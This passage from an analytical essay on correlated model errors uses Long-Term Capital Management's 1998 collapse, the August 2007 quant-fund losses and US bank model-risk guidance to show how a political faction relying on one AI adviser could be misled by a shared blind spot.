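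Errors can also be correlated across decisions when the model has no blind spot. Suppose ten bills depend on whether the prime minister stays healthy, and nobody can foresee her illness. Even a perfect forecaster would give each bill a good chance of passing and be wrong about all ten if she fell ill. If a faction asked, though, the forecaster could warn it that the ten bills would probably pass or fail together, which a model with a blind spot would not do.

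Ten failures from an unforeseeable illness reduce the total number of right decisions as much as ten failures from a false assumption. But the cause affects what the faction should do. Better advice can remove a false assumption, whereas the faction can protect itself against such an illness only by spreading its efforts or keeping reserves.

### Calibrated on average, wrong throughout one class

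A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Suppose the adviser gives a 70% chance of success to each of 1,000 recommendations, 900 on domestic matters and 100 on foreign ones. It is right on 75% of the domestic recommendations (675) and 25% of the foreign ones (25), or 700 in all, so its calibration is perfect. But on foreign matters the faction would do much better by always doing the opposite of what the adviser recommends.

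The good average depends on the mix of decisions. If a border dispute made half of the faction's decisions foreign, the hit rate would fall to 50%, even though the model had not changed and the adviser still gave every recommendation a 70% chance.

The remedy is to check calibration separately for each subject, but this is unreliable when each subject has few decisions. Suppose the faction becomes suspicious of any subject on which the adviser gets three or fewer of ten recommendations right. An adviser with a true 70% hit rate would fail that test about 1% of the time, and one with a 25% hit rate about 78% of the time, so the test works fairly well for a single subject. But across twenty subjects, an adviser with a true 70% hit rate on all of them has a 19% chance of failing at least one by luck. The faction must also sort its decisions by the right feature. If the adviser fails on decisions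 that involve personal pride, sorting them into foreign and domestic may not reveal the problem.

Banks used credit ratings that sorted investments too coarsely. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that for a time in the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated investments as equally low in risk, whether they were the debt of a sound company or slices of a pool of risky mortgage securities. Jorion reports that the Swiss bank UBS estimated the risk of its AAA-rated slices of loan pools from the yields on ordinary AAA corporate bonds, so its risk system gave no warning.

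The mistake also led UBS to invest more in the slices, which seemed riskless and paid substantially more than other safe investments. They spread through all the bank's units, and UBS lost $19 billion on them in 2007. Anyone who chooses according to a model's estimates will tend to choose whatever the model overrates. If the adviser overestimates the faction's chances in referendums, it will recommend more referendums, and a larger share of decisions will fall within the blind spot.

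### What a thousand successes prove

Suppose an adviser has made 1,000 recommendations and none has failed. If the outcomes are independent and each recommendation fails with probability f, the chance of no failures is (1−f)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when f is about 0.3%, and smaller for any higher f, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes.

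Now suppose that the 1,000 recommendations all fell within five independent crises. In each crisis, the adviser either read the situation correctly and everything it recommended worked, or misread it and everything failed. The record then contains only five independent tests. If c is the chance of a misreading in any one crisis, the chance of five correct readings is (1−c)⁵. An adviser that misreads about 45% of crises would therefore still have a 5% chance of producing the same unbroken record.

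The 45% is only an upper limit, since an adviser that never fails would have the same record. It measures failures per crisis, while the 0.3% measures failures per recommendation, and a faction that could lose everything in the next crisis needs the per-crisis figure. Lowering the limit to 10% would require a record of 29 crises without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would require 299. Even then, the limit applies only to crises similar to those in the record.

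The bound on mistaken readings depends little on the assumption that a mistaken reading spoils every recommendation in a crisis. If it spoiled only a tenth of them, 200 recommendations would still almost certainly include a failure, so the bound would stay at about 45%. The damage would be smaller, though, since about 4.5% of all recommendations would fail at that bound.

Correlation weakens evidence of skill in the same way. Suppose the faction thinks its adviser is equally likely to be right 55% of the time or 50% of the time, and then sees it get 60 of 100 decisions right. If the decisions are independent, the better adviser is about 4.5 times as likely to produce this result, and the faction should raise its probability of having that adviser from 50% to 82%. If the decisions came in ten batches of ten, and every batch succeeded or failed as a whole, the record is equivalent to six successes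 in ten, and the probability rises only to 54%.

A common cause can also stay inactive for nearly the whole record. Kimball cites a study by Booth and Broussard of shares and real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property and trade on the stock exchange. Among negative returns, the correlation between the two was 0.834. Without the most negative 1% of returns, it was 0.214. Removing extreme values usually lowers a correlation, which explains part of the drop. But an investor who had seen only the milder losses would have expected holding both to give much more protection in a crash than it would have.

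Some strategies produce a good record because their risk is concentrated in rare events. Jorion cites Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical fund invented by the economist Andrew Lo. It uses borrowed money to sell options on a stock index, which amounts to insuring other investors against large market moves. The fund earns a steady return as long as nobody exercises the options, so each quiet year improves its record without reducing what it would lose in a crash. An investor who saw only the returns would be misled, but one who saw a list of the fund's holdings would recognize the danger immediately. For a faction, the equivalent of that list is an account of the assumptions behind its adviser's recommendations.

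### Model risk in bank supervision

In the United States, the standard definition of model risk for fifteen years came from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance. They defined model risk as the potential for harm from "decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports." They gave two main reasons for this risk. A model may contain fundamental errors, or people may use a sound model incorrectly, for example in an environment it wasn't designed for.

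The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to consider model risk in the aggregate, including dependencies among models, shared assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could affect several models at once. They were addressing banks with many models, but a faction that uses one model for everything has a simpler form of the same exposure.

New guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has since replaced SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April 2026. The OCC (2026) rescinded its own version of the 2011 document, along with others such as its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. The 2011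 version also named poor strategic decisions and damage to reputation as possible results, so the older definition suits a political faction better. The new text keeps the warning about common assumptions and data almost word for word.

The new guidance is weaker and narrower. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which includes the language models behind most AI advisers, and agentic AI, which can act with some independence. The agencies call these systems novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management.

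On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the federal government's new name for AI. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes the framework. It creates no new requirements for banks, but it recognises that validating a system once may be insufficient if its outputs vary from run to run, or if its behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications. Updates also affect the value of a track record, because if a developer updates the faction's adviser every few months, some of its past successes belong to a model that the faction no longer uses.

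### What validation can reveal about a common cause

Validation means checking that a model performs as intended. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC divided it into examining the model's design, continuously monitoring the model, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened.

Of these methods, only examining the design can reveal a common cause before it produces errors. A reviewer who reads that a model treats a bond and its default swap as the same exposure can object immediately. The agencies wanted this reviewer to have the competence to see the problem, an incentive to raise it and enough influence to get the model changed. The method works best when somebody has written the assumptions down. A language model has no such list, and if asked to state its assumptions, it may leave out the one that matters. In their 2026 guidance, the agencies accept that, for some models, measures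 of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. But agreement with another model offers limited reassurance, and the 2011 guidance cautioned against taking "a false degree of comfort" from it.

Monitoring includes recording overrides, the cases in which people reject the model's output. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, overrides that consistently improve the results are often a sign that the model needs revision. A faction could keep such a record with little effort. If its members are right most of the time when they overrule the adviser on trade union matters, they have probably found a blind spot.

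Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that its developers did not use to build it. Banks back-test value at risk, an estimate of the loss that they should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. UBS should have had two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. Jorion reports that it had none in 2006 and 29 in 2007, all in the second half of the year.

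The result for 2006 was no cause for alarm, since an accurate model would produce a year without exceptions about 8% of the time. The investment bank Bear Stearns used a stricter test, with 13 expected exceptions a year, and it also had none in 2006. If days were independent, an accurate model would produce that result about three times in a million. In 2007 the bank had 27 exceptions, nearly all in the second half, although the 2006 result had suggested that its model overstated risk. A back-test on a quiet period can therefore fail to show that a model understates risk, and can even suggest that it overstates it.

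Once a common cause starts producing errors, back-testing can reveal it quickly, particularly if someone looks for clusters. Jorion recounts that in December 2006 Goldman Sachs noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded the forecast for several days in a row. It investigated and cut its exposure well before the worst of the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and OCC likewise advised banks to check whether such exceptions cluster, and whether an unexpected result comes from an omitted factor, another flaw in the model, or chance.

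A faction would learn much more slowly. In the two-regime example, it starts out 10% confident that the adviser's hit rate is 28% rather than 58%. If the rate is 28%, the faction will typically need about 24 decisions to become 90% confident of it. At 100 decisions over four years, that takes about a year, and about 17 of the 24 recommendations will be wrong. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the faction knows both possible hit rates and can tell immediately which decisions were mistakes. When a lack of data prevents proper validation, the Federal Reserve's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told managers to pay even more attention to a model's limitations and, if necessary, restrict its use.

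Success makes people less willing to look for a model's errors. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users seldom challenge a model when its output favours them, and may wrongly take good results as proof that model risk is low. The agencies considered validation particularly important in benign periods, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

Stress testing changes an assumption to see how the results change, so it can be done before a failure. A faction could ask the adviser to reconsider its last 100 decisions, assuming that provincial voters care more about prestige than prices. If 70 recommendations change, those 70 depended on one belief, whatever their subject, which a string of successes could not have shown. The test is less reliable with a language model, which may state the new assumption but still reason partly from the old one.

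People can also run the test backwards. Jorion cites the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, on reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts with a disaster, such as insolvency, and looks for events that could lead to it. The faction would start with the loss of its party's leadership and look for the single false belief that would make the most recommendations wrong. This method suits the search for a common cause because it starts from many failures at once.

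Adding a safety margin to each forecast does little to protect against a model's blind spots. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted that an extreme value from a model's range of outcomes may not be cautious if the range itself is wrong. A faction that acts only when its adviser gives at least a 70% chance of success gains little protection if the adviser gives 90% to everything in its blind spot.

Both forms of stress testing depend on somebody thinking of the right assumption and wanting to know the answer. Jorion cites research by Löffler, who found that standard statistical models of American house prices would have included the actual fall in their range of forecasts. He also cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who argued that large banks ran no meaningful stress tests because they expected regulators to rescue them. If both are right, the banks could have tested for the fall but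 had no incentive to do so. Members of a faction who owe their position to the adviser's early successes may also prefer not to know how the adviser could fail.

Testing does not help against events that nobody has imagined. Jorion recommends that banks acknowledge such risks, hold more capital than their models require and plan what to do when trouble starts. A faction has no capital of this kind, but it can keep allies who joined for reasons other than the adviser's strategy, and avoid letting its survival depend on a single recommendation.

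## Long-Term Capital Management, 1994 to 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy people, that nearly collapsed in September 1998. To limit risk, its partners added safety margins to their estimates, tested the portfolio against events such as a stock-market crash or a default by Italy, and required investors to leave their money in the fund for at least three years. The fund still lost 44% of its capital in August 1998, when trades that had seemed unrelated lost money together.

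John Meriwether, who had led a celebrated group of traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded LTCM. His partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel Prize in 1997. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie later interviewed several partners and some of their competitors. *Arbitrage*, a chapter of his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), reports the correlations that the fund observed and assumed. These figures are the recollections of the partners, who had an interest in seeming careful.

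### A convergence trade

LTCM specialised in convergence trades, which are bets that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. One involved the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell. They had separate shareholders but ran a single business, and under a 1907 agreement they split its net income 60 to 40. Their shares should therefore have traded at a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. The likely reasons included differences in how countries taxed dividends, and LTCM expected a change in British tax law to remove much of the gap.

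Suppose that a holding of Shell shares and a holding of Royal Dutch shares pay the same income, but the Shell holding costs $100 million and the Royal Dutch holding $108 million. The fund borrows the Royal Dutch shares, sells them for $108 million and buys the Shell shares for $100 million. If the two prices later meet, the fund can sell the Shell shares, buy back the Royal Dutch shares for the same sum, return them to the lender and keep $8 million, less its costs. The profit is the same even if a fall in the oil price has halved the value of both companies by then.

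The trade loses money if the gap widens. If Royal Dutch rises to $117 million and Shell stays at $100 million, the fund has a paper loss of $9 million. The trade is now more attractive, because anyone who opens it at these prices can expect to gain $17 million, but the fund can benefit only if it can wait for the gap to close.

Most such gaps were much smaller than 8%, so LTCM magnified its profits by borrowing. MacKenzie describes a typical trade in interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange a fixed stream of interest for a floating one. LTCM took a $5 billion position with only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital. About $50 million covered the part of the price that lenders would not finance, and the rest was a reserve against losses. The trade earned $35 million in eight months or less, a return of 0.7% on the position and 28% to 35% on the capital. But a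 2% to 2.5% fall in the position's value would have used up all of that capital.

The partners did not consider this reckless because the position had to make a profit if they held it until the bond matured and the swap expired, whatever prices did in between. They mainly needed to be able to finance it until then.

### Twenty trades and their correlations

No single trade could ruin the fund, so its overall risk depended mostly on how many trades might lose money at the same time. The trades looked unrelated. Some depended on the yields of American mortgage securities, and others on Italian government bonds, the shape of the Japanese yield curve (how interest rates vary with the length of a loan), or whether particular mergers would go through. In five years of data, the correlations between positions were typically 0.1 or lower.

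LTCM's partners knew that they and other traders might create some correlation by holding the same positions, so they assumed correlations of about 0.3 in their analyses. They also raised their estimates of how much individual prices would move. For the American swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on swaps and the yield on similar government bonds, they assumed a standard deviation of 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points) a year instead of the 12 they had observed. According to the partner Richard Leahy, correlations jumped to about 0.7 during the crisis.

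The effective-number formula shows what these figures mean for twenty trades of equal size and risk.

| Correlation between trades | Where the figure comes from | Effective number of trades | Standard deviation of the total, relative to independent trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | Upper end of what LTCM usually observed | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | What LTCM assumed for safety | 3.0 | 2.6 |
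| 0.7 | The crisis of 1998 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the twenty trades equivalent to only about seven independent ones. Assuming 0.3 left a substantial margin, since it cut that number by more than half. But a fund that borrowed as much as seemed safe at 0.3 would have carried about one and a half times its intended risk at 0.7.

Over four years, the annual volatility of the fund's value was 11%, below the 14.5% the risk model had estimated and the 20% LTCM had told investors to expect. The partners took this low volatility as evidence that they were running the fund conservatively.

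### From 43% a year to a rescue

Investors earned 19.9% after fees in roughly the last ten months of 1994, 42.8% in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. In 1997 they earned 17%, which disappointed the partners. Stulz (2008) recounts in *Risk Management Failures* that the partners wanted to match the profits of the previous two years, and at the end of 1997 they returned about $2.7 billion to investors, some 36% of the fund's capital. According to a US government inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund apparently kept its positions as large as before.

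LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of its own capital. At the end of August, it had more than $125 billion in assets on its balance sheet, about 26 times its capital at the start of the year. It reportedly had over 60,000 trades on its books.

LTCM's first losses came before any crisis. In July, the conglomerate that had bought Salomon Brothers closed the bank's American arbitrage desk, where Meriwether's group had once worked, and ordered a quick sale of the desk's positions. Many of these positions resembled LTCM's, so the sale moved prices against the fund.

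On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and let the currency fall. Traders had expected the government to print money instead. LTCM had little invested in Russia, but other investors had lost heavily there and sold other assets to raise cash. Soon many investors wanted only the safest and most easily sold assets, a reaction called a flight to quality. LTCM had mostly bought the riskier or harder-to-sell asset in each pair and sold the safer one short, so it lost on both sides. On 21 August it lost $550 million, as swap spreads widened in the United States and Britain and a merger it had bet on fell through.

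| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion | |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion | −15% |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion | −44% |
| 22 September | $0.6 billion | −74% |

The September figure comes from *Case Study* (2006) by Sungard, a firm that supplied risk software to banks, and the other figures come from the President's Working Group. At the end of August the fund's assets were more than 54 times its remaining capital, because it had lost capital much faster than it could sell its positions.

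On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors about the August loss and invited them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and the prices of assets that LTCM was thought to own fell at once. Even hurricane bonds, whose value depends on the weather, dropped by 20% that day, although LTCM held few of them and the risk of hurricanes had not risen.

LTCM's contracts required it to hand over collateral whenever prices moved against it. Hardly anyone was trading, so prices were uncertain, and banks that feared LTCM's collapse protected themselves by choosing estimates that entitled them to more collateral. Together, the banks made that collapse more likely. According to LTCM partner Eric Rosenfeld, this cost the fund about $1 billion on its stock-index options alone, nearly half of what it lost in September.

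On 23 September 1998, after talks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The original owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could together lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. A dollar invested at the start would have grown to about $2.80 by the end of 1997 and, if left in the fund, would have been worth roughly 24 cents after the rescue.

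### A short history and one covariance matrix

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argues that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history, concentrated its risk, and used the same covariance matrix both to choose positions and to measure their risk. A covariance matrix is a table of the variance of each position and the covariance of each pair.

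Using the same correlation estimates to choose trades and to measure their risk creates a bias even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose a fund can choose among many pairs of bonds, buying one bond in each pair and selling the other short. Every bond has a volatility of 10%, and the true correlation within every pair is 0.90, so each hedged pair has a volatility of about 4.5%. Estimates from two years of data vary by chance from 0.85 to 0.95. A program that minimizes measured risk will choose the pairs estimated at 0.95, and their volatility calculated from those estimates will be about 3.2%. The true risk is 41% higher, so a fund that borrows up to a fixed risk limit will borrow 41% too much.

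An estimate from other years would be less likely to repeat the mistake, because the pairs were not chosen for looking safe in those years. The adviser that overrates the faction's chances in referendums, and so recommends more of them, makes the same mistake.

Jorion also argues that this method leads a fund to take positions that look like arbitrage in recent data but are bets against extreme events, much like selling options. Like Lo's hypothetical fund, such positions look almost riskless in most short histories, so a fund seeking high returns at low measured risk will favour them. LTCM also sold large quantities of actual options. In 1997 the prices of five-year options on the S&P 500 share index implied a volatility of 20% a year or more, while the index's actual volatility had been 10% to 13% for several years. LTCM bet that the options were too expensive. By September 1998 their implied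 volatility had risen to about 30%.

The record supports the complaint about short history. Sungard reports that bonds of different credit quality had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 over two years, which fell to 0.80 during the crisis. Citing Jorion, it adds that the correlation had been as low as 0.75 in 1992, just before the start of any five-year sample that ended in 1997 or 1998. For a pair of bonds with equal volatility, a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 doubles the risk of the hedged position. The fund therefore lost protection both when the two sides of a trade moved together less and when separate trades moved together more.

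LTCM's safety margins suggest that it did not simply trust its data. But the partners set those margins by raising the correlations seen in quiet years, and they might have reached a very different figure by estimating how high correlations could go in a panic. The President's Working Group likewise criticised models built only on very recent prices, because they may understate both the size of shocks and the correlation between them.

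Higher correlation alone cannot account for the 44% loss in August. A volatility of 14.5% a year is about 4.2% a month. Raising the correlation between twenty equal trades from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase that to about 6.1%, and the loss would still be about seven standard deviations. If the return of capital then raised the fund's risk by half, the loss would still be more than four standard deviations. The individual trades must also have moved much further than the model predicted. The American swap spread rose by 23 basis points, from an average of 41 in June and July to an average of 64 in September. With a standard deviation of 15 basis points a year, a typical move over two and a half months would have been about 7.

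The model also had no factor for the price of liquidity, meaning how much extra investors will pay for an asset they can sell quickly. Sungard argues that LTCM had a huge exposure to this price. Across many markets, the fund had usually bought the less liquid asset and sold the more liquid one, so a rise in the price of liquidity would hurt most of its trades at once. The President's Working Group judged that the fund had spread its money across global markets but was "not very well diversified as to strategy." It was generally betting that spreads would narrow.

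### Imitators who sold together

MacKenzie accepts that there was a flight to quality but argues that it wasn't the whole cause. LTCM's profits had attracted imitators. Bosses at other firms asked their traders why they could not earn as much, and a trader who took one side of an LTCM trade could often guess the other. No one else held the whole portfolio, but other banks and funds together held much of it. MacKenzie calls these overlapping positions a "superportfolio".

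Otherwise unrelated trades then had the same owners. An owner who lost money on one trade might sell another to raise cash, which lowered its price and caused losses for everyone else who held it. LTCM's partners had expected that when a gap between two prices widened, other arbitrageurs would see a bargain and close it. But many of those arbitrageurs already held the trade and could not wait for the gap to close. Hedge-fund investors tended to withdraw after losses of around 15%, and managers at a cautious British bank ordered its traders out of swap positions that would probably have made money in the end.

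A flight to quality and a mass sale by imitators would usually move prices in the same direction. MacKenzie therefore looked for cases in which they would not, such as France, where LTCM had bought the more liquid asset. A flight to quality should have widened the French swap spread, while forced sales of positions like LTCM's should have held it down.

| Country | LTCM's position in swap spreads | Average spread, June–July 1998 (basis points) | Average spread, September 1998 | Rise |
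|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gains if the spread narrows | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Britain | Gains if the spread narrows | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Gains if the spread widens | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The spreads rose most where LTCM had bet against a rise. Some of the difference reflects lower starting levels in France and Japan, but the percentage rises follow a similar order, at 77% in Britain, 56% in the United States, 35% in France and 21% in Japan. Stock-index options showed the same pattern. LTCM had sold long-dated options on five of the six indices that MacKenzie compared, and the volatility implied by their prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points. On the Japanese index, where LTCM had sold none, it rose by 4.7 points.

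MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen largest positions. The price movements in all nine fitted his explanation. Five did not fit a flight to quality, and the other four possibly did not.

These comparisons are good evidence that who owned a trade affected its price, but they don't identify the sellers. MacKenzie did not know what the imitators held, so he used LTCM's portfolio as a stand-in. Sales by LTCM itself, or by traders who expected it to fail, would leave the same pattern. He also got the prices from JWM Partners, the firm that LTCM's partners set up afterwards, and they had an interest in blaming other people's sales.

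MacKenzie compares the 1998 crisis with September 2001, when the 11 September attacks also set off a flight to quality. JWM Partners held a portfolio broadly similar to LTCM's but roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's interviewees estimated that by then arbitrageurs had perhaps a tenth as much money in such trades as in 1998. This supports his view, though less strongly than it seems to, because JWM Partners had also borrowed less, and either difference could have saved it.

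One part of his account is more doubtful. He suggests that banks may have had to sell because their regulatory capital requirements depended on value at risk, which rises when markets become volatile. *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* reports Jorion's reply that those requirements adjusted too slowly to force sales, because they were based on an average over the previous 60 days. This answers the point about regulation, but traders may still have been unable to wait. Many banks also set their own risk limits, and one trader told MacKenzie that managers closed positions as soon as a desk reached its limit.

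### A gamble that went badly

Stulz doubts that a large loss, even one of 70%, shows that risk management failed. He imagines that in January 1998 the partners could choose trades with a 99% chance of earning 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70%, for an expected return of about 24%. If they knew these odds, they would have measured the risk correctly and made a good bet even if they lost 70%.

The argument is sound, but Stulz goes too far when he says that the loss in his example is no evidence of whether the managers misjudged its probability. It is some evidence that they did, though a single loss can't settle the matter. He compares the 1% chance with a 25% chance, which would cut the expected return to 1.25%. Four good years followed by a disaster are about eight times as likely if the chance is 25% as if it is 1%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now be almost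 90% confident of the higher one, and someone who had thought the higher one only 10% likely should now put it at nearly 50%.

The partners' statements are better evidence that the model was wrong. LTCM had told investors to expect a loss of more than 20% in only one year out of 50, and it was down by more than half by the end of August 1998. Meriwether told MacKenzie that the world had changed and "we hadn't recognized it." Stulz allows that correlations may jump unpredictably, and that if risk managers know this, a high correlation is bad luck rather than an error. LTCM would fit that case only if its model had given some weight to correlations near 0.7. The surviving figures show that the firm allowed for correlations up to 0.3 as a safety margin and ran stress tests for particular disasters, none of which involved many investors leaving its trades at once.

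Stulz's argument refutes the idea that the partners were gambling with other people's money, because they had almost $2 billion of their own in the fund at the start of 1998.

### Model, borrowing and the behaviour of others

The fund lost about $4.2 billion between January and 22 September, or roughly 3.4% of its assets. That would have been a modest loss for an investor who held the same portfolio without borrowing, but it was a disaster for LTCM because the fund had borrowed heavily. If the partners had kept the $2.7 billion they returned in 1997 and suffered the same dollar losses, they would have had about $3.3 billion left on 22 September instead of $0.6 billion. The losses might also have been smaller, because the banks would have had less reason to fear a default and demand collateral.

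MacKenzie considers the leverage explanation almost a truism, like blaming a plane crash on the plane's having left the ground. He notes that LTCM's leverage of about 27 to 1 in early 1998 equalled the average of the five largest investment banks. But the President's Working Group thought that the fund's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio, and banks have other income to draw on. The plane comparison also leaves out the partners' choice to raise the leverage when they returned capital to investors.

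The model overestimated how much the partners could safely borrow. It allowed too little for large moves, for a general rise in the price of liquidity, and for correlations far above those of the previous five years. The partners could have corrected much of this with information available at the time, such as the bond correlations of 1992. The individual trades were mostly sound. LTCM had predicted that Royal Dutch's premium over Shell would disappear. The premium went above 17% during the crisis and disappeared in the spring of 2001, when the original fund no longer existed.

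Correlations jumped partly because of other people's behaviour, and no study of past prices would have revealed all of it. The superportfolio was new, so its collapse had no precedent in the data. The partners' one clue was that good opportunities, as Rosenfeld recalled, were drying up year after year, which is what one would expect if more people were making the same trades. The partners responded to the lower profits by returning capital, so the imitation that made the trades more dangerous also led them to increase their borrowing.

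As other investors copied LTCM's trades, the fund's separate trades became correlated with each other. The Italian bond market had little to do with the price of Shell shares before the same investors held both. After that, a loss on one could cause them to sell the other. Something similar happened in August 2007 to funds that traded shares by computer. A faction would face this risk if its successes led other groups to adopt the same adviser. Its decisions on taxes and party rules might be unrelated, but if many groups followed the same advice on both, one public failure could discredit them all.

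## Shared methods in quantitative funds, mortgage securities and election forecasts

LTCM's imitators set out to copy its trades, but traders can also reach the same positions independently by analysing the same data with the same methods. Hedge funds that chose shares by computer seem to have done this before August 2007.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

These funds bought several hundred stocks that their models ranked highly and sold short an equal value of stocks that ranked poorly, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. But many of them lost heavily in the second week of August, and on the first two days of the losses no other type of hedge fund reported major trouble. The press reported that some funds lost 5% to 30% that month. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies, the firm behind Medallion, was down 8.7% by 10 August. David Viniar,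 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so his remark is better evidence of a faulty risk model than of bad luck.

The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy in their place. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better, in proportion to how far each share was from the average. The strategy profits when prices bounce back, as they often do after a large buyer or seller has temporarily moved them. It loses when the buying or selling continues to move prices the next day, so losses suggest that somebody is selling off a large portfolio over several days.

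Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on almost all American common shares, ignoring trading costs. They also calculated its returns at 8-to-1 leverage, with $25 million of capital supporting $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales.

| Date in August 2007 | Basic strategy | With 8 to 1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
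| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week (sum of daily returns) | −0.43% | −1.72% |

In 2006 the basic strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%. If daily returns were independent, the three-day loss would be 7.6 standard deviations, yet the strategy's return for the full week was unremarkable.

Leverage of 8 to 1 was plausible in 2007. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more money was invested in the same opportunities. By 2007, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 to match what the strategy had earned at 2 to 1 in 1998. At 8 to 1, a manager who kept every position would have finished the week down less than 2%. One who halved the positions on Wednesday evening, a prudent response to losing 16% in two days, would have finished down about 8%.

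Khandani and Lo propose that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly sold off a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its trades moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio, and those funds then cut their own positions, much as LTCM's imitators seem to have done in 1998. By Friday the selling had stopped and most of the price changes had reversed.

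Several details fit this account. The S&P 500 index rose on both 7 and 8 August, so bad news about the economy is an unlikely cause. The losses reversed on Friday, which would not have happened if they had reflected a lasting change in what the companies were worth. Simulated losses were worst among mid-sized companies, reaching 9.33% over three days in one group. One would expect such funds to concentrate there, because the strategy earned little on the largest companies and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk.

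Quantitative managers can end up with similar portfolios without coordinating, because they study the same price history and so tend to find the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well. Many also use the same few commercial risk models. Khandani and Lo illustrate the danger with a strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. Its forecasts are worthless, but if several large funds adopted it and one suddenly sold out, the others would lose money just as real funds did in August 2007.

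The losses are therefore weak evidence of whether the funds' forecasts were any good. Khandani and Lo conclude that the funds' risk models may have failed instead, because they treated volatility as external when the popularity of the funds' strategies was helping to create it. They tested their own strategy on data from August and September 1998, when LTCM was collapsing, and found no sign of stress, so a manager who had tested a similar strategy against that crisis would have been reassured.

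Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, then examined individual transactions. They built five portfolios from well-known measures. Three measured how cheap a share is, and two measured how strongly its price or the company's earnings have been growing. For each day, they calculated how much of the variation in trading activity between shares the five measures explained. The figure never passed 5% before July 2007 but exceeded 10% in early August, as one would expect if investors were selling off portfolios built on such measures. All five portfolios recovered sharply on 10 August.

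The transactions also point to a second cause, a shortage of buyers. Khandani and Lo simulated a trader who buys and sells every five minutes to profit from brief price swings, much as some high-speed hedge funds do. In late July this trader earned an average of 0.04% to 0.07% per interval, but on 8 August it lost an average of 0.19%. Stock-exchange specialists have a duty to keep trading in such conditions, but hedge funds can stop. Khandani and Lo suspect that many did so from 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for the shares that others were trying to sell.

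All this evidence is indirect, as they stress. It cannot show whether the first sale was forced or whether several managers independently chose to cut their risk, because either would leave the same pattern in prices. The finding that similar portfolios fell together is better supported than any account of who started the selling.

A faction can lose by following good advice if other factions receive the same advice. If a small party holds the balance of power and five factions are each soundly advised to court it, the party can demand more, and all five may end up with a worse deal than any of them would have struck as the only one negotiating.

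### Mortgage securities and one assumed number

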